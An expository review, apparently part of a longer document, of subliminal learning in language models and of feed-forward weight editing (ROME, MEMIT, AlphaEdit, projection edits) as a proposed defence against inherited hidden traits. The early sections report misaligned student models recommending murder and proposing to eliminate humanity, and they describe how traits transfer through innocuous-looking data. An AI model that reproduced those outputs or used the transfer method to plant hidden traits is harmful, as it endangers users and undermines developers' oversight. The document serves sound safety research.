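# Detecting and Editing Hidden Behavioural Traits in the Feed-Forward Layers of Language Models

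## Hidden traits, feed-forward layers and the proposal to edit them

Subliminal learning is the transfer of a behavioural trait from one language model to another through training data unrelated in meaning to the trait. Alex Cloud and colleagues described it in a 2025 preprint, and *Nature* published their paper in April 2026. In their best-known experiment, they instructed OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to love owls, had it write number sequences, and trained a second copy of GPT-4.1 on those numbers. The second copy came to prefer owls too. This matters for safety because developers now train many models on text that other models wrote, and someone inspecting the owl data would see only numbers. One proposed safeguard is to detect such traits from activity in the trained model's feed-forward layers, one of the two main kinds of component in a language model, and remove them by changing a small number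 of weights.

Researchers call the model that generates the data the teacher and the model that learns from the data the student. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) gives a typical exchange in which the prompt lists the numbers 192, 437, 362, 144 and 711 and asks for up to ten more, and the owl-loving teacher gives a list that begins 654, 823, 571. A filter removes every reply that contains anything except numbers in the requested format. The student starts from the same base model as the teacher and is fine-tuned, or trained further, on the remaining prompts and replies. It never receives the instruction about owls. According to Nature Asia's *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026), the student mentioned the teacher's favourite animal or tree more than 60% of the time, against 12% for a student whose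 teacher had no favourite. The effect also appeared when the teacher wrote code instead of numbers.

Cloud and colleagues then repeated the experiment with a misaligned teacher, one that tended to give harmful answers, and filtered out numbers with negative associations. The student still became harmful. The title of Live Science's *'The best solution is to murder him in his sleep'* quotes the student's advice to a user who was fed up with their husband. When the researchers asked what it would do as ruler of the world, the student proposed eliminating humanity to end suffering.

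A developer can produce a misaligned teacher by accident through emergent misalignment, which is broadly harmful behaviour that appears after training on a narrow set of bad examples. Nature Asia's *Misaligned LLMs may spread bad behaviour across tasks* (2026) summarises an experiment in which Jan Betley and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks to write insecure code. The resulting model gave misaligned answers to a set of unrelated questions about 20% of the time, while the original model gave none. If such a model wrote training data for its successors, they could acquire its misalignment as a hidden trait, a lasting behavioural tendency that neither ordinary use nor inspection of the training data reveals. Oskar Hollinsworth of the research nonprofit FAR.AI, who reviewed the subliminal learning paper for *Nature*, told Live Science that such accidents are more likely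 than misuse at the largest companies.

### Why the two models need a common origin

Cloud and colleagues found transfer mainly where teacher and student came from the same base model, and they offered a theory of why. As Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, summarise it, a student that shares the teacher's initial weights will, under suitable conditions, move in a direction aligned with the teacher when it trains on the teacher's outputs. The simplest case takes a few lines of algebra. Suppose the teacher's weights differ from the common starting point by a small change $\Delta_T$. Let $J$ be the matrix of derivatives of the model's outputs, on the number prompts, with respect to its weights. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about $J\Delta_T$. One training step of size $\eta$ on the squared difference changes the student's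 weights by

$$\Delta_S = \eta\, J^{\top} J\, \Delta_T, \qquad\text{so that}\qquad \Delta_S\cdot\Delta_T = \eta\,\lVert J\Delta_T\rVert^2 \ge 0 .$$

Under this approximation, the student cannot move away from the teacher, whatever the prompts are about, and training on the numbers can also transfer some of what $\Delta_T$ encodes. A student with different starting weights has a different $J$, so the guarantee no longer holds.

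The algebra assumes a teacher whose weights have changed, but the owl teacher was only given an instruction. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) found in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* that such an instruction acts much like a fixed vector added to the model's internal activity, and that the student learns to reproduce that vector. Different models represent the same concept differently, so a vector that helps predict one model's numbers helps little with another's.

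Later experiments have found exceptions to the common-origin rule, but large transfer from number sequences has mostly needed a common origin. Tang and colleagues trained many pairs of small open models from the Pythia family and counted a student as a success if it gave the target animal a higher probability than every control student did. Among the successes, the median rise was 35.3 percentage points when teacher and student were the same model, and 0.8 points when their initial weights and the order of their pretraining data both differed. *Beyond Owls* (2026) reports a test with a skill, counting letters. A Nemotron student with a different base model from its teacher scored 9.5%, against 9.3% for its control, although the same model reached 80.9% when trained directly on the task. Developers train many models on the output of earlier versions, so teacher and student often have a common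 origin.

In *Instilling Behavior by Not Training on Specific Random Numbers*, Long and Paulo (2026) trained models on uniformly random numbers, without a teacher. By leaving selected numbers out of the training loss, they changed which animal the models named as their favourite. The most effective numbers differed between models, and even between versions of one model that started from different random seeds, so a filter has no fixed list of suspicious numbers to search for. This is a good reason to examine the student as well as its data, and Cloud and colleagues call for safety tests that monitor a model's internal mechanisms.

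### What a feed-forward layer computes

A language model works on tokens, which are words, parts of words or numerals. For each token it keeps a running vector called the residual stream, a list of 4,096 numbers in Meta's Llama 2 7B. The vector passes through a stack of blocks, each with an attention layer and a feed-forward layer. Attention carries information between tokens, so that the vector for "it" can take in something from the vector for "owl" earlier in the sentence. The feed-forward layer, also known as the MLP (for multi-layer perceptron), processes every token separately. Both layers add their output to the stream. If $a^{l}$ is the attention output of block $l$ and $f^{l}$ the feed-forward output, then

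$$h^{l} = h^{l-1} + a^{l} + f^{l}.$$

After the last block the model converts the vector into a probability for each possible next token.

In its plain form a feed-forward layer has two weight matrices with a simple non-linear function $\phi$ between them. It is easiest to read as a sum over neurons:

$$\mathrm{FF}(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{N} \phi(k_i\cdot x + b_i)\, v_i + c .$$

Here $x$ is the token's vector entering the layer, and $b_i$ and $c$ are learned constants. Each neuron $i$ has a key $k_i$, which determines what it responds to, and a value $v_i$, which it writes into the residual stream. The product $k_i\cdot x$ measures how well the input matches the key. The function $\phi$ turns the match into a strength, usually close to zero for a poor match, and the layer adds up the values, each multiplied by its strength.

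This interpretation comes from Mor Geva and colleagues, who pointed out in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (2020) that a feed-forward layer's formula is almost the same as that of an older design, the neural memory. The only difference is that a neural memory normalises its strengths to sum to one. Geva and colleagues conjectured that each key captures a pattern in the preceding text and that its value represents the tokens likely to follow that pattern.

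Most current models use a gated form with three matrices, which Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *EVA*, set out as the basis for an editing method. In terms of single neurons it is

$$m_i = \sigma(g_i\cdot x)\,(u_i\cdot x), \qquad \mathrm{FF}(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{N} m_i v_i = W_{\text{down}}\, m .$$

A neuron now has two input vectors, $g_i$ from the gate projection and $u_i$ from the up-projection, and it contributes strongly only if both products are large. If the second product is negative, the neuron subtracts its value. The values are the columns of the last matrix, the down-projection $W_{\text{down}}$. Confusingly, people who write about editing often use "key" for the whole vector of strengths $m$, not for the weights of a single neuron. The final step is linear in both forms, since multiplying $m$ by the last matrix gives the output, so an editor can compute a change to $W_{\text{down}}$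 by solving a linear equation.

Llama 2 7B has 11,008 neurons in each of its 32 feed-forward layers, or 352,256 in all. Single neurons can correspond more or less closely to something a person would recognise. In *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders*, Ye, Suzuki and colleagues (2025) compared neurons with features from sparse autoencoders, which are auxiliary networks that break a model's activity into simpler parts. One test measured how well a classifier could predict properties of a text from either the neurons or the autoencoder features. In Google's Gemma 2 2B, the neurons scored 0.827 and the autoencoder features 0.846. The small difference favours reading the layer directly, which avoids training an extra network. But a transformer with random weights scored 0.798 on the same test, so a good score is weak evidence that the trained model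 relies on those properties.

### How researchers train, read and steer a trait

In most of these experiments the student learns through a LoRA (low-rank adaptation) adapter. The original weight matrix $W$ stays frozen, and training fits an addition $\Delta W = BA$, where $B$ has only $r$ columns and $A$ only $r$ rows. The rank $r$ limits how complex the change can be; at rank 1, each adapted matrix gains a single new output direction. Feng and colleagues found that students acquire the hidden trait more readily at low rank. After training on 25,800 number sequences from a teacher with a preference for cats, a student with rank-1 adapters named the cat as its favourite animal 87% of the time, while a student whose weights could all change freely did so 3% of the time. The simplicity of a low-rank change might make it easier to find and undo, but the adapters sat on all the attention and feed-forward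 matrices, so even the rank-1 change could be spread across many of them.

A probe is a simple classifier that predicts a property from a model's activations. In *Model Surgery*, Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024) averaged the hidden states over all the tokens in each text and trained a linear probe on the averages to distinguish toxic from non-toxic text. The probe was about 90% accurate on new examples.

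A steering vector is a direction which, added to the residual stream, moves behaviour towards a trait. Blank and colleagues compute one by running the same prompts $x$ twice, once after an instruction that induces the trait and once after a neutral one, and averaging the difference in the residual stream $h$:

$$v = \mathbb{E}_x\big[\,h(\text{trait instruction},x) - h(\text{neutral instruction},x)\,\big].$$

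### The proposal

Together, these ideas suggest editing a trait by finding its direction with a probe or a steering vector, changing the feed-forward weights that respond to that direction or write along it, and testing the result. In *Model Surgery*, for example, Wang and colleagues use their toxicity probe to select 16,384 gate vectors that point away from the toxic direction, then shift those vectors towards it. Neurons that are normally inactive during toxic text then become active and steer the output away from toxicity.

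Other papers propose such edits for different targets. *EVA* addresses jailbreaks, prompts that trick a model past its safety training, by altering the down-projection so that internal patterns typical of harmful requests lead to a refusal. *BiasGym* (2025) addresses social stereotypes and first injects the bias deliberately, because a bias that appears reliably is easier to trace to particular components. *Steer2Edit* (2026) adapts steering into permanent edits of individual components and warns that the same technique could remove a model's safeguards.

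Uppaal, Dey and colleagues (2025) make the fullest general case for editing in *Model Editing as a Robust and Denoised variant of DPO*, which contrasts "alignment through tuning" with "alignment through editing". They argue that tuning needs much data and computing power, and that it may change surface behaviour more than what underlies it, since users can still easily jailbreak tuned models. Editing, they say, is fast, needs few examples and makes an explicit change that others can inspect. They concede that it remains a niche practice, partly because nobody understands its wider side effects well.

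An editor targeting toxic sentences, jailbreak prompts or stereotypes knows at the outset what to look for and can collect examples of it. This isn't the case for hidden traits. For example, someone who received the owl-trained student without its history would have no reason to build an owl probe.

### Editing a fact and editing a disposition

Model editing was first used to change facts. Whether it also works on traits was already in dispute in 2023, when *How model editing could help with the alignment problem* (Ripa, 2023) discussed the question on the AI Alignment Forum. The standard edit works on a triplet of subject, relation and object. For example, "The Eiffel Tower is in Paris" becomes (Eiffel Tower, located in, Paris), and the editor replaces Paris with Rome. Locate-then-edit methods assume that some feed-forward layer, when given a representation of the Eiffel Tower, produces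 an output that makes "Paris" likely, and they compute a direct change to that layer's weights.

Ripa saw two reasons to hope that some later form of editing could help align AI systems. John Wentworth had argued that, with perfect tools for interpreting a model, one could find the part that searches for ways to reach a goal and point it at a better goal. OpenAI had also just announced a plan to automate the search for problematic internals in models, and patching them automatically would be a natural next step.

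Ripa, however, thought that editing facts was the wrong tool, and used a thought experiment to explain why. Suppose a developer wants to stop a chatbot from helping anyone find poisonous mushrooms. The developer lists every poisonous species with its habitats and replaces the object in each triplet with an unrelated one of the same type. The chatbot then has no usable facts on the subject, but if it were disposed to harm its users, it could still praise foraging, play down the dangers, or claim that governments had eradicated poisonous mushrooms long ago. A user could also restore the missing facts by pasting in a document, and any association the developer left off the list would remain in the model. Because deleting information does not delete a goal, Ripa concluded that research should aim at editing goals themselves. In a comment, the forum user Roger Dearnaley suggested a target of this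 kind that no triplet can express, which was to make a model unable to accurately predict text by people with sociopathy, to the extent that it differs from other people's text.

The difficulty is that a disposition has no single subject. A preference for owls can appear in a reply about favourite animals, in a bedtime story or in the choice of an example, and no one word in the prompt sets it off. Huang, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Model Editing as a Double-Edged Sword*, try to keep the triplet by putting a whole scenario in the subject's place, with the model's behaviour in that scenario as the object. Their formal aim is to turn a model $f$ into an edited model $f^{*}$ such that

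$$f^{*}(x)\approx y^{*}\ \text{ for } x\in\mathcal{X}_{E}, \qquad f^{*}(x)=f(x)\ \text{ for } x\notin\mathcal{X}_{E},$$

where $\mathcal{X}_{E}$ is the set of inputs that the edit should affect and $y^{*}$ the behaviour the editor wants there. The second condition is the demand for locality. For the Eiffel Tower, $\mathcal{X}_{E}$ is a modest set of questions about where the tower stands. For emergent misalignment it takes in a request for philosophical thoughts, a complaint about a husband and a coding task, and nobody can write down its boundary. Huang and colleagues also report that edits to particular scenarios can shift a model's moral behaviour across many others, for better or worse. That may be encouraging for someone who wants to change a disposition, but it also means that the edit was not local.

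Projection edits, which stop a matrix from writing along a chosen direction, avoid the problem of the subject because they apply to every input. But the direction has to capture the trait and nothing else.

### What the proposal needs

Editing can safeguard against inherited traits only if the trait has a definite location in the network, it can be read there, an editor can remove it without other damage, and there is some way to prove that it is gone.

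A steering vector alone does not show where in the model a trait arises. Each layer adds its output to the residual stream, so a direction found there at block 20 may come from any earlier attention or feed-forward layer. Uppaal and colleagues edit only feed-forward matrices and list this as a limitation of their method, since attention governs how the model uses what those matrices store.

A trait can be readable in a weak sense, where a probe recognises it after someone has supplied labelled examples, or in a strong sense, where an inspector discovers it before anyone has named it. The safeguard needs the strong sense, because otherwise an editor can act only on traits that people have already noticed. *Steering Language Models with Weight Arithmetic*, a forum post on steering models along directions in their weights, warns that the method may steer a model away only from misalignment that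 humans can detect, and fail to suppress subtler kinds. Even when a probe succeeds, the model may not use the information that the probe picks up.

Whether a trait can be removed without damaging the model depends on how cleanly it separates from everything else the model has learned. Uppaal and colleagues say that their method leaves some of the toxicity if they choose too few directions, and may remove useful abilities or subtleties of style if they choose too many.

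Proof that the trait has gone is the most demanding of the four, because an edit can suppress a trait without removing it. Full removal leaves nothing for a new prompt or a little further training to bring back. No finite set of questions can establish that for every possible input, so in practice the standard has to be that determined attempts to revive the trait fail. Even a simple check can mislead. Feng and colleagues found that many of their unedited student models answered "Qwen", the model's own name, when asked for a favourite animal in one word, but still brought the teacher's animal into their answers to everyday questions.

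## The mathematics of editing a feed-forward layer

The last step of a feed-forward layer is linear, so we can treat the down-projection $W$ as a memory that maps a key $k$, the vector of neuron strengths, to a value $Wk$. Locate-then-edit methods change $W$ so that a chosen key produces a different value. Current methods build on ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), which Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*.

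The idea that a matrix can serve as a memory goes back to 1972. Stack the keys already in the memory as the columns of a matrix $K$ and their values as the columns of $V$. With more pairs than the matrix can store exactly, the best $W$ is the one that minimises the squared error $\lVert WK-V\rVert^2$. Setting the derivative to zero gives

$$W\,KK^{\top} = VK^{\top}.$$

The matrix $C = KK^{\top}$ summarises which directions the old keys point in, and how often. Nobody knows which pairs training stored in a given layer, or whether training solved anything like this problem. Meng and colleagues assume that the trained $W$ already satisfies the equation, and estimate $C$ by running Wikipedia text through the model and recording the keys.

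### ROME: changing one fact

To make the key $k_*$ produce the value $v_*$, ROME finds the matrix $W'$ that minimises $\lVert W'K-V\rVert^2$ subject to $W'k_*=v_*$. Since $W$ is assumed to be the least-squares solution, the error of any other matrix $W'$ exceeds that of $W$ by exactly $\lVert (W'-W)K\rVert^2$. ROME therefore enforces the new association while changing the old outputs as little as possible.

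The standard way to minimise under a constraint is to attach a vector of multipliers $\Lambda$ to it:

$$L = \tfrac12\lVert W'K-V\rVert^2 - \Lambda^{\top}(W'k_*-v_*).$$

Setting the derivative with respect to $W'$ to zero gives $W'C = VK^{\top} + \Lambda k_*^{\top}$. Subtracting the original equation, $WC=VK^{\top}$, removes the unknown $V$ and leaves $(W'-W)C=\Lambda k_*^{\top}$. As $C$ is symmetric, and assuming that it has an inverse,

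$$W' = W + \Lambda\,(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}.$$

Multiplying both sides by $k_*$ and using $W'k_*=v_*$ fixes $\Lambda$, and the result is ROME's update:

$$W' = W + \frac{(v_*-Wk_*)\,(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}}{(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}k_*}.$$

The added matrix is a column times a row, so it has rank one. The column $v_*-Wk_*$ is the gap between the wanted value and the present one. The row determines how strongly each incoming key triggers that correction. For any other key $q$ the output changes by

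$$W'q-Wq = \frac{k_*^{\top}C^{-1}q}{k_*^{\top}C^{-1}k_*}\,(v_*-Wk_*),$$

which is the same correction multiplied by a number that measures the overlap between $q$ and $k_*$.

The formula also gives the total squared change that an edit makes to the layer's outputs on the old keys, which is $\lVert v_*-Wk_*\rVert^2 / (k_*^{\top}C^{-1}k_*)$. The denominator is large when the old keys seldom point along $k_*$, so editing an unusual key disturbs those outputs less than editing a common one.

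### Finding the layer, the key and the value

To choose a layer, Meng and colleagues used a form of activation patching called causal tracing. They ran a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", added noise to the subject's tokens, and then restored internal states from the clean run to see which ones made the model predict "Seattle" again. In GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion parameters), feed-forward layers in the middle of the network had a strong effect at the last token of the subject. Restoring ten neighbouring feed-forward layers there raised the probability of the right answer by up to 6.6 percentage points on average, compared with 1.6 for ten attention layers. Restoring a single feed-forward layer had almost no effect. Meng and colleagues also conjectured that any of the middle layers could store any fact equally well. If so, a successful edit to one layer shows that the layer can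 hold the new fact, but is weaker evidence of where the old one was stored.

To compute the key $k_*$, the editor has the model generate 50 random texts of two to ten tokens, puts each in front of the subject's name, and records the vector of neuron strengths at the subject's last token. The key is the average of these vectors. Averaging makes it depend more on the subject than on the text before it.

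To choose the value $v_*$, the editor keeps the weights fixed and uses gradient descent to find a vector that makes the model predict the new object when it replaces the layer's output at that token. A second term in the objective penalises changes to the model's predictions after "The Space Needle is a", so that the model still identifies the Space Needle as a tower after the edit moves it to Paris. The editor then computes the weight update. Only $v_*$ depends on the relation, because $k_*$ comes from the subject's name. Any prompt that mentions the Space Needle therefore retrieves the new value, whichever relation the prompt concerns. The association is also stored in only one direction. Meng and colleagues note that "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle" needs a separate edit.

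### A worked example

Let $W$ and $C$ both be the $2\times2$ identity matrix. The layer returns every key unchanged, and the old keys point equally in both directions. The editor wants $k_*=(1,0)$ to give $v_*=(0,1)$. The present output is $Wk_*=(1,0)$, so the correction is $(-1,1)$, and

$$W' = \begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix}-1\\1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&0\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}0&0\\1&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

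The edited key now gives $(0,1)$, as intended. The key $(0,1)$ has no overlap with the edited key and still gives $(0,1)$. But the key $(0.6,0.8)$, which used to give $(0.6,0.8)$, now gives $(0,1.4)$. The edit changes each key's output in proportion to its overlap with the edited key, so this key, with an overlap of 0.6, receives 60% of a correction meant only for the edited key.

The matrix $C$ can shift this damage from common keys to rare ones. Suppose the old keys include nine further copies of $(0.6,0.8)$. Then $C$ becomes the identity plus nine times the product of that key with its own transpose. By the same derivation, $(0.6,0.8)$ now receives only 9% of the correction, but $(0,1)$, which was previously unaffected, receives $-64\%$ of it and comes out as $(0.64,0.36)$. Some later descriptions of ROME, including the one in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"* (Suresh and Hariharan,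 2026), leave out $C$ and so hide this trade-off.

### MEMIT: many facts and several layers

ROME's constraint covers one fact at a time. Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, extended the approach to thousands of facts with a method called MEMIT. Stack the new keys in $K_1$ and the wanted values in $V_1$, and call the old ones $K_0$ and $V_0$. MEMIT minimises the squared error on both sets together:

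$$\lVert (W+\Delta)K_0-V_0\rVert^2+\lVert (W+\Delta)K_1-V_1\rVert^2 .$$

Setting the derivative to zero and subtracting $WK_0K_0^{\top}=V_0K_0^{\top}$, as before, leaves $\Delta\,(K_0K_0^{\top}+K_1K_1^{\top}) = (V_1-WK_1)K_1^{\top}$. With $R=V_1-WK_1$ for the gaps and $C_0=K_0K_0^{\top}$,

$$\Delta = R\,K_1^{\top}\,(C_0+K_1K_1^{\top})^{-1}.$$

Meng and colleagues estimate $C_0$ as $\lambda$ times the average of $kk^{\top}$ over a sample of text. The factor $\lambda$, typically about 15,000, sets the weight of old knowledge relative to new knowledge.

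*A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) describes ROME and MEMIT as two versions of one objective that combines preservation and memorisation. ROME imposes memorisation as an equality constraint, while MEMIT minimises the memorisation error together with the preservation error. MEMIT therefore does not guarantee that any single edit is made in full. In the worked example, with $C_0$ equal to the identity, it would move the output for $(1,0)$ only halfway, to $(0.5,0.5)$. For a single fact, the edit covers a fraction $s/(1+s)$ of the gap between the old output and the target, where $s=k_*^{\top}C_0^{-1}k_*$. Raising $\lambda$ lowers $s$, which protects the old outputs better but completes less of the edit.

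MEMIT also spreads each edit across several layers, because tracing suggested that several layers contribute to recalling a fact. In GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, it edits layers 3 to 8. It first computes the change to the residual stream after layer 8 that would make the model produce the new fact. It then edits layer 3 to supply a sixth of that change, layer 4 to supply a fifth of what is still missing, and so on until layer 8 supplies the remainder. It reruns the model after each step because changing one layer alters the next layer's keys.

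*Rethinking Residual Distribution in Locate-then-Edit Model Editing* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found a fault in this division. The editor computes the change for the last layer, but an earlier layer needs a different vector to convey the fact, because its output passes through further layers. The two vectors grew less alike as the distance between the layers increased. Li and colleagues also derived an upper bound on the resulting error in the weights. The bound grows with that distance and with the number of facts, though the actual error may grow more slowly. They propose editing only the first and last layers of the range and computing the required change separately for each.

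### AlphaEdit: protecting chosen keys

Both ROME and MEMIT keep old outputs close to what they were, without fixing any of them exactly. Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaEdit*, turn preservation into a constraint. They multiply the update on the right by a projection matrix $P$ that deletes the part of any key lying in the directions of the protected keys $K_0$. Since $PK_0=0$,

$$(W+\Delta P)K_0 = WK_0 ,$$

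so the layer's output for every protected key stays the same, however large $\Delta$ is.

Fang and colleagues take their protected keys from 100,000 Wikipedia facts, so $K_0$ has 100,000 columns. To avoid working with a matrix that large, they compute $P$ from the much smaller matrix $K_0K_0^{\top}$. If $K_0K_0^{\top}x=0$, then $x^{\top}K_0K_0^{\top}x=\lVert K_0^{\top}x\rVert^2=0$, so $x$ is orthogonal to every protected key. The eigenvectors of $K_0K_0^{\top}$ with eigenvalue zero therefore span the free directions. The projection is $P=\hat U\hat U^{\top}$, where the columns of $\hat U$ are those eigenvectors.

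The editor then drops the preservation term from MEMIT's objective and minimises

$$\lVert (W+\Delta P)K_1-V_1\rVert^2+\lVert \Delta P\rVert^2+\lVert \Delta PK_p\rVert^2 .$$

The second term keeps the update small. The third discourages changes to the outputs for $K_p$, the keys of facts from earlier rounds of editing. The solution, which the editor adds to $W$, is

$$\Delta P = RK_1^{\top}P\,(K_pK_p^{\top}P+K_1K_1^{\top}P+I)^{-1}.$$

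In the two-dimensional example, suppose the editor protects $(0.6,0.8)$ and omits the penalty on size. The new matrix sends $(1,0)$ to $(0,1)$ and leaves $(0.6,0.8)$ unchanged, but it now sends $(0,1)$ to $(0.75,0.25)$. ROME's matrix approaches this one as the number of copies of $(0.6,0.8)$ among its old keys grows without limit. If the editor also protected $(0,1)$, no free direction would remain, so $P$ would be zero and no edit would be possible.

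That last case matters in practice because 100,000 keys far outnumber the neurons in a layer of this size, and eigenvalues are rarely exactly zero. Fang and colleagues treat every eigenvalue up to $10^{-2}$ as zero, so the preservation is approximate. The squared changes on the protected keys can total up to a hundredth of $\lVert\Delta P\rVert^2$. Earlier edits are protected even less, since only a penalty discourages changes to them.

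The guarantee also covers only a matrix's outputs for a sample of keys, not the model's behaviour as a whole. A prompt's answer is certain to stay the same only if the protected set covers the keys of all its tokens in every edited layer. Suresh and Hariharan point out that the sample is taken before editing begins, and that the guarantee is of little use if the editor has picked the wrong token or module. They also tried AlphaEdit on Google's Gemma 2, which rescales the feed-forward output before adding it to the residual stream, and suggest that this breaks the assumptions behind the projection. The preservation identity still holds, because an unchanged output is still unchanged after rescaling. However, the rescaling may invalidate the calculation of $v_*$, which assumes that the layer's output is added directly to the stream.

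### The projection edit

ROME, MEMIT and AlphaEdit all need to know which keys to change. A projection edit needs only a direction in the residual stream. Let $u$ be a vector of length one that represents the trait, obtained from a probe or a steering vector. The editor wants $u^{\top}W'k=0$ for every key $k$, so that the layer never writes along $u$, and wants each output to stay as close as possible to $Wk$. For a single key, the nearest vector with no component along $u$ is

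$$Wk-u\,(u^{\top}Wk) = (I-uu^{\top})\,Wk .$$

The same matrix achieves this for all keys at once, so

$$W' = (I-uu^{\top})\,W .$$

The derivation doesn't involve $C$, because a single edit can make the best correction for every key at once. To remove several directions, an editor makes them perpendicular, puts them in the columns of a matrix $U$, and replaces $uu^{\top}$ with $UU^{\top}$. Uppaal and colleagues use this form to remove a small set of toxic directions from feed-forward weights. Nadaf (2026) tried it on a broader disposition in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, removing directions associated with a reckless persona from the matrices that write to the residual stream.

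With $u=(1,0)$, the edited matrix in the worked example has rows $(0,0)$ and $(0,1)$. It maps the key $(1,0)$ to the zero vector rather than to a replacement output. The different edits give the following outputs:

| Edit | Output for (1, 0) | Output for (0, 1) | Output for (0.6, 0.8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (0.6, 0.8) |
| ROME | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (0, 1.4) |
| ROME, with (0.6, 0.8) a common key | (0, 1) | (0.64, 0.36) | (0.51, 0.89) |
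| MEMIT | (0.5, 0.5) | (0, 1) | (0.3, 1.1) |
| AlphaEdit, protecting (0.6, 0.8), no size penalty | (0, 1) | (0.75, 0.25) | (0.6, 0.8) |
| Projection, $u=(1,0)$ | (0, 0) | (0, 1) | (0, 0.8) |

### Why a disposition suits a projection

ROME's update and the projection edit both have rank one. Written as a column times a row, they are

$$\Delta_{\text{ROME}} \propto (v_*-Wk_*)\,(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}, \qquad \Delta_{\text{proj}} = -\,u\,(W^{\top}u)^{\top}.$$

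In ROME, the row comes from the key of one subject, so the edit acts on inputs that resemble that subject. The projection takes its row from the layer's weights instead, so it acts on any key that would have made the layer write along $u$, in proportion to how much the layer would have written.

Many prompts can bring out a preference for owls, and they produce different keys. A ROME edit to one of these keys affects the others only as far as they overlap with it, so the rest of the preference remains. An editor could list many such keys and use MEMIT, but each would need its own target value, and the edit would still reach unlisted prompts only through overlap. The keys are also likely to be common, since the trait appears in ordinary text, and common keys are harder to change without disturbing other outputs. AlphaEdit cannot change the layer's output at all for a key $k$ that is a linear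 combination of protected keys, because $Pk=0$ and no choice of $\Delta$ has any effect. A projection edit covers all these inputs without a list, provided that the layer expresses the preference by writing along one direction.

The key-value form may still work for dispositions that have a recognisable trigger. For the jailbreak defence *EVA*, Wang and colleagues combine the keys that harmful words produce in a range of requests into a single key, which amounts to a fact edit with "harmful request" as its subject. This depends on harmful requests having keys in common, and a preference that appears in unrelated conversations may have no such shared keys.

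A projection removes everything the layer writes along $u$, for any purpose, and this breadth is also its main risk. Over the old keys, the squared changes to the layer's output add up to $u^{\top}WCW^{\top}u$, the total squared amount the layer wrote along $u$ before the edit. The editor can reduce this total only by choosing a different direction. If the owl direction also encodes that a text is about owls, the edited layer stops supplying that information for zoology questions too.

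A small error in the direction does a different kind of harm, because the edit leaves part of the trait in place and alters unrelated inputs. Suppose the trait lies along $(1,0)$, but the editor's probe returns $(0.8,0.6)$. After the projection, the key $(1,0)$ becomes $(0.36,-0.48)$, so 36% of the trait remains. The key $(0,1)$, which was unrelated to the trait, becomes $(-0.48,0.64)$ and now has a component of $-0.48$ along the trait direction.

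Even if $u$ is the right direction, the guarantee covers only one matrix. Attention layers, other feed-forward layers and the initial token vectors can still write along $u$, and an editor who wants to stop them must also apply the projection to the matrix each one writes with. The plain form of the feed-forward layer adds a constant to its output, and the projection must be applied to that constant too. Models like Gemma 2 rescale each coordinate by a different amount after the projection, which can bring back a component along $u$. If later layers can produce the same behaviour from other directions, removing $u$ everywhere will not remove the behaviour.

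### Efficacy, generalisation and locality

Researchers judge fact edits mainly by three scores. Efficacy is the share of edits that succeed on the prompt used to make them. Generalisation is the share that succeed on rephrasings of that prompt. Locality, which many papers call specificity, is the share of related but separate facts that the model still gets right. If an edit makes the model say that Michael Jordan plays baseball, "What sport does Michael Jordan play professionally?" tests generalisation and "What sport does Kobe Bryant play?" tests locality.

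CounterFact, the collection of 21,919 false statements that Meng and colleagues built to test ROME, turns these into comparisons of probabilities. Let $o$ be the original object, $o^{*}$ the new one, and $P'$ the edited model's probability. An edit passes if

$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{efficacy:}\quad & P'(o^{*}\mid \text{edit prompt}) > P'(o\mid \text{edit prompt}),\\
\text{generalisation:}\quad & P'(o^{*}\mid \text{rephrased prompt}) > P'(o\mid \text{rephrased prompt}),\\
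\text{locality:}\quad & P'(o\mid \text{neighbouring subject}) > P'(o^{*}\mid \text{neighbouring subject}).
\end{aligned}
$$

Neighbouring subjects are those for which the original object is the true answer. Researchers often combine the three scores in a harmonic mean, which falls sharply if any one score is poor. They also check the edited model's writing for repetition, because a model that outputs "baseball baseball baseball" would pass the first two tests.

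The comparison is lenient, because an edit passes the efficacy test if the new object has a probability of 2% and the old one 1%, even if the model would say something else. The older question-answering benchmark zsRE is stricter, since the new object has to be the model's top prediction. But its locality test is weaker, because it uses an unrelated fact chosen at random. Meng and colleagues found that this test barely detects damage. The overlap formula predicts this, since a random fact's key is likely to be far from the edited one. CounterFact instead uses ten prompts about neighbours for each edit.

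Ten prompts are still a small sample of the inputs near an edited key. In *Beyond Local Edits*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) test the surrounding region by adding random noise to the vectors that represent a prompt's tokens. They measure how similar the model's final internal states are for the same noisy input before and after the edit. Methods that scored well on the usual benchmarks did markedly worse on this test.

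For a trait, efficacy is the drop in how often the trait appears on the kind of prompt used to find the direction, and generalisation is the drop on other kinds of prompt. A tester also needs a way to recognise the trait in free text, since there are no competing answers to compare. Locality is the hardest of the three to adapt to traits. Liu and colleagues' proposed measure counts every change near the edited input as damage, which is reasonable for a fact about one basketball player. But a successful edit to a trait should change the model's behaviour on a wide range of inputs, so the tester has to decide whether each change was part of the trait.

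## Experiments on where an inherited trait is stored

Applying a projection to the wrong matrix leaves the trait in place, so the first step is to find the right one. This is easier for a trait acquired through subliminal learning than for one from pretraining, because the student differs from its base model only by what fine-tuning added. If that addition is a LoRA adapter, an experimenter can switch its parts on and off separately. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) did this in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* and traced most of the effect to feed-forward layers in the first half of the network. Other experiments have transferred traits through attention alone, so the location may depend on how the student was trained.

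### How to test a location

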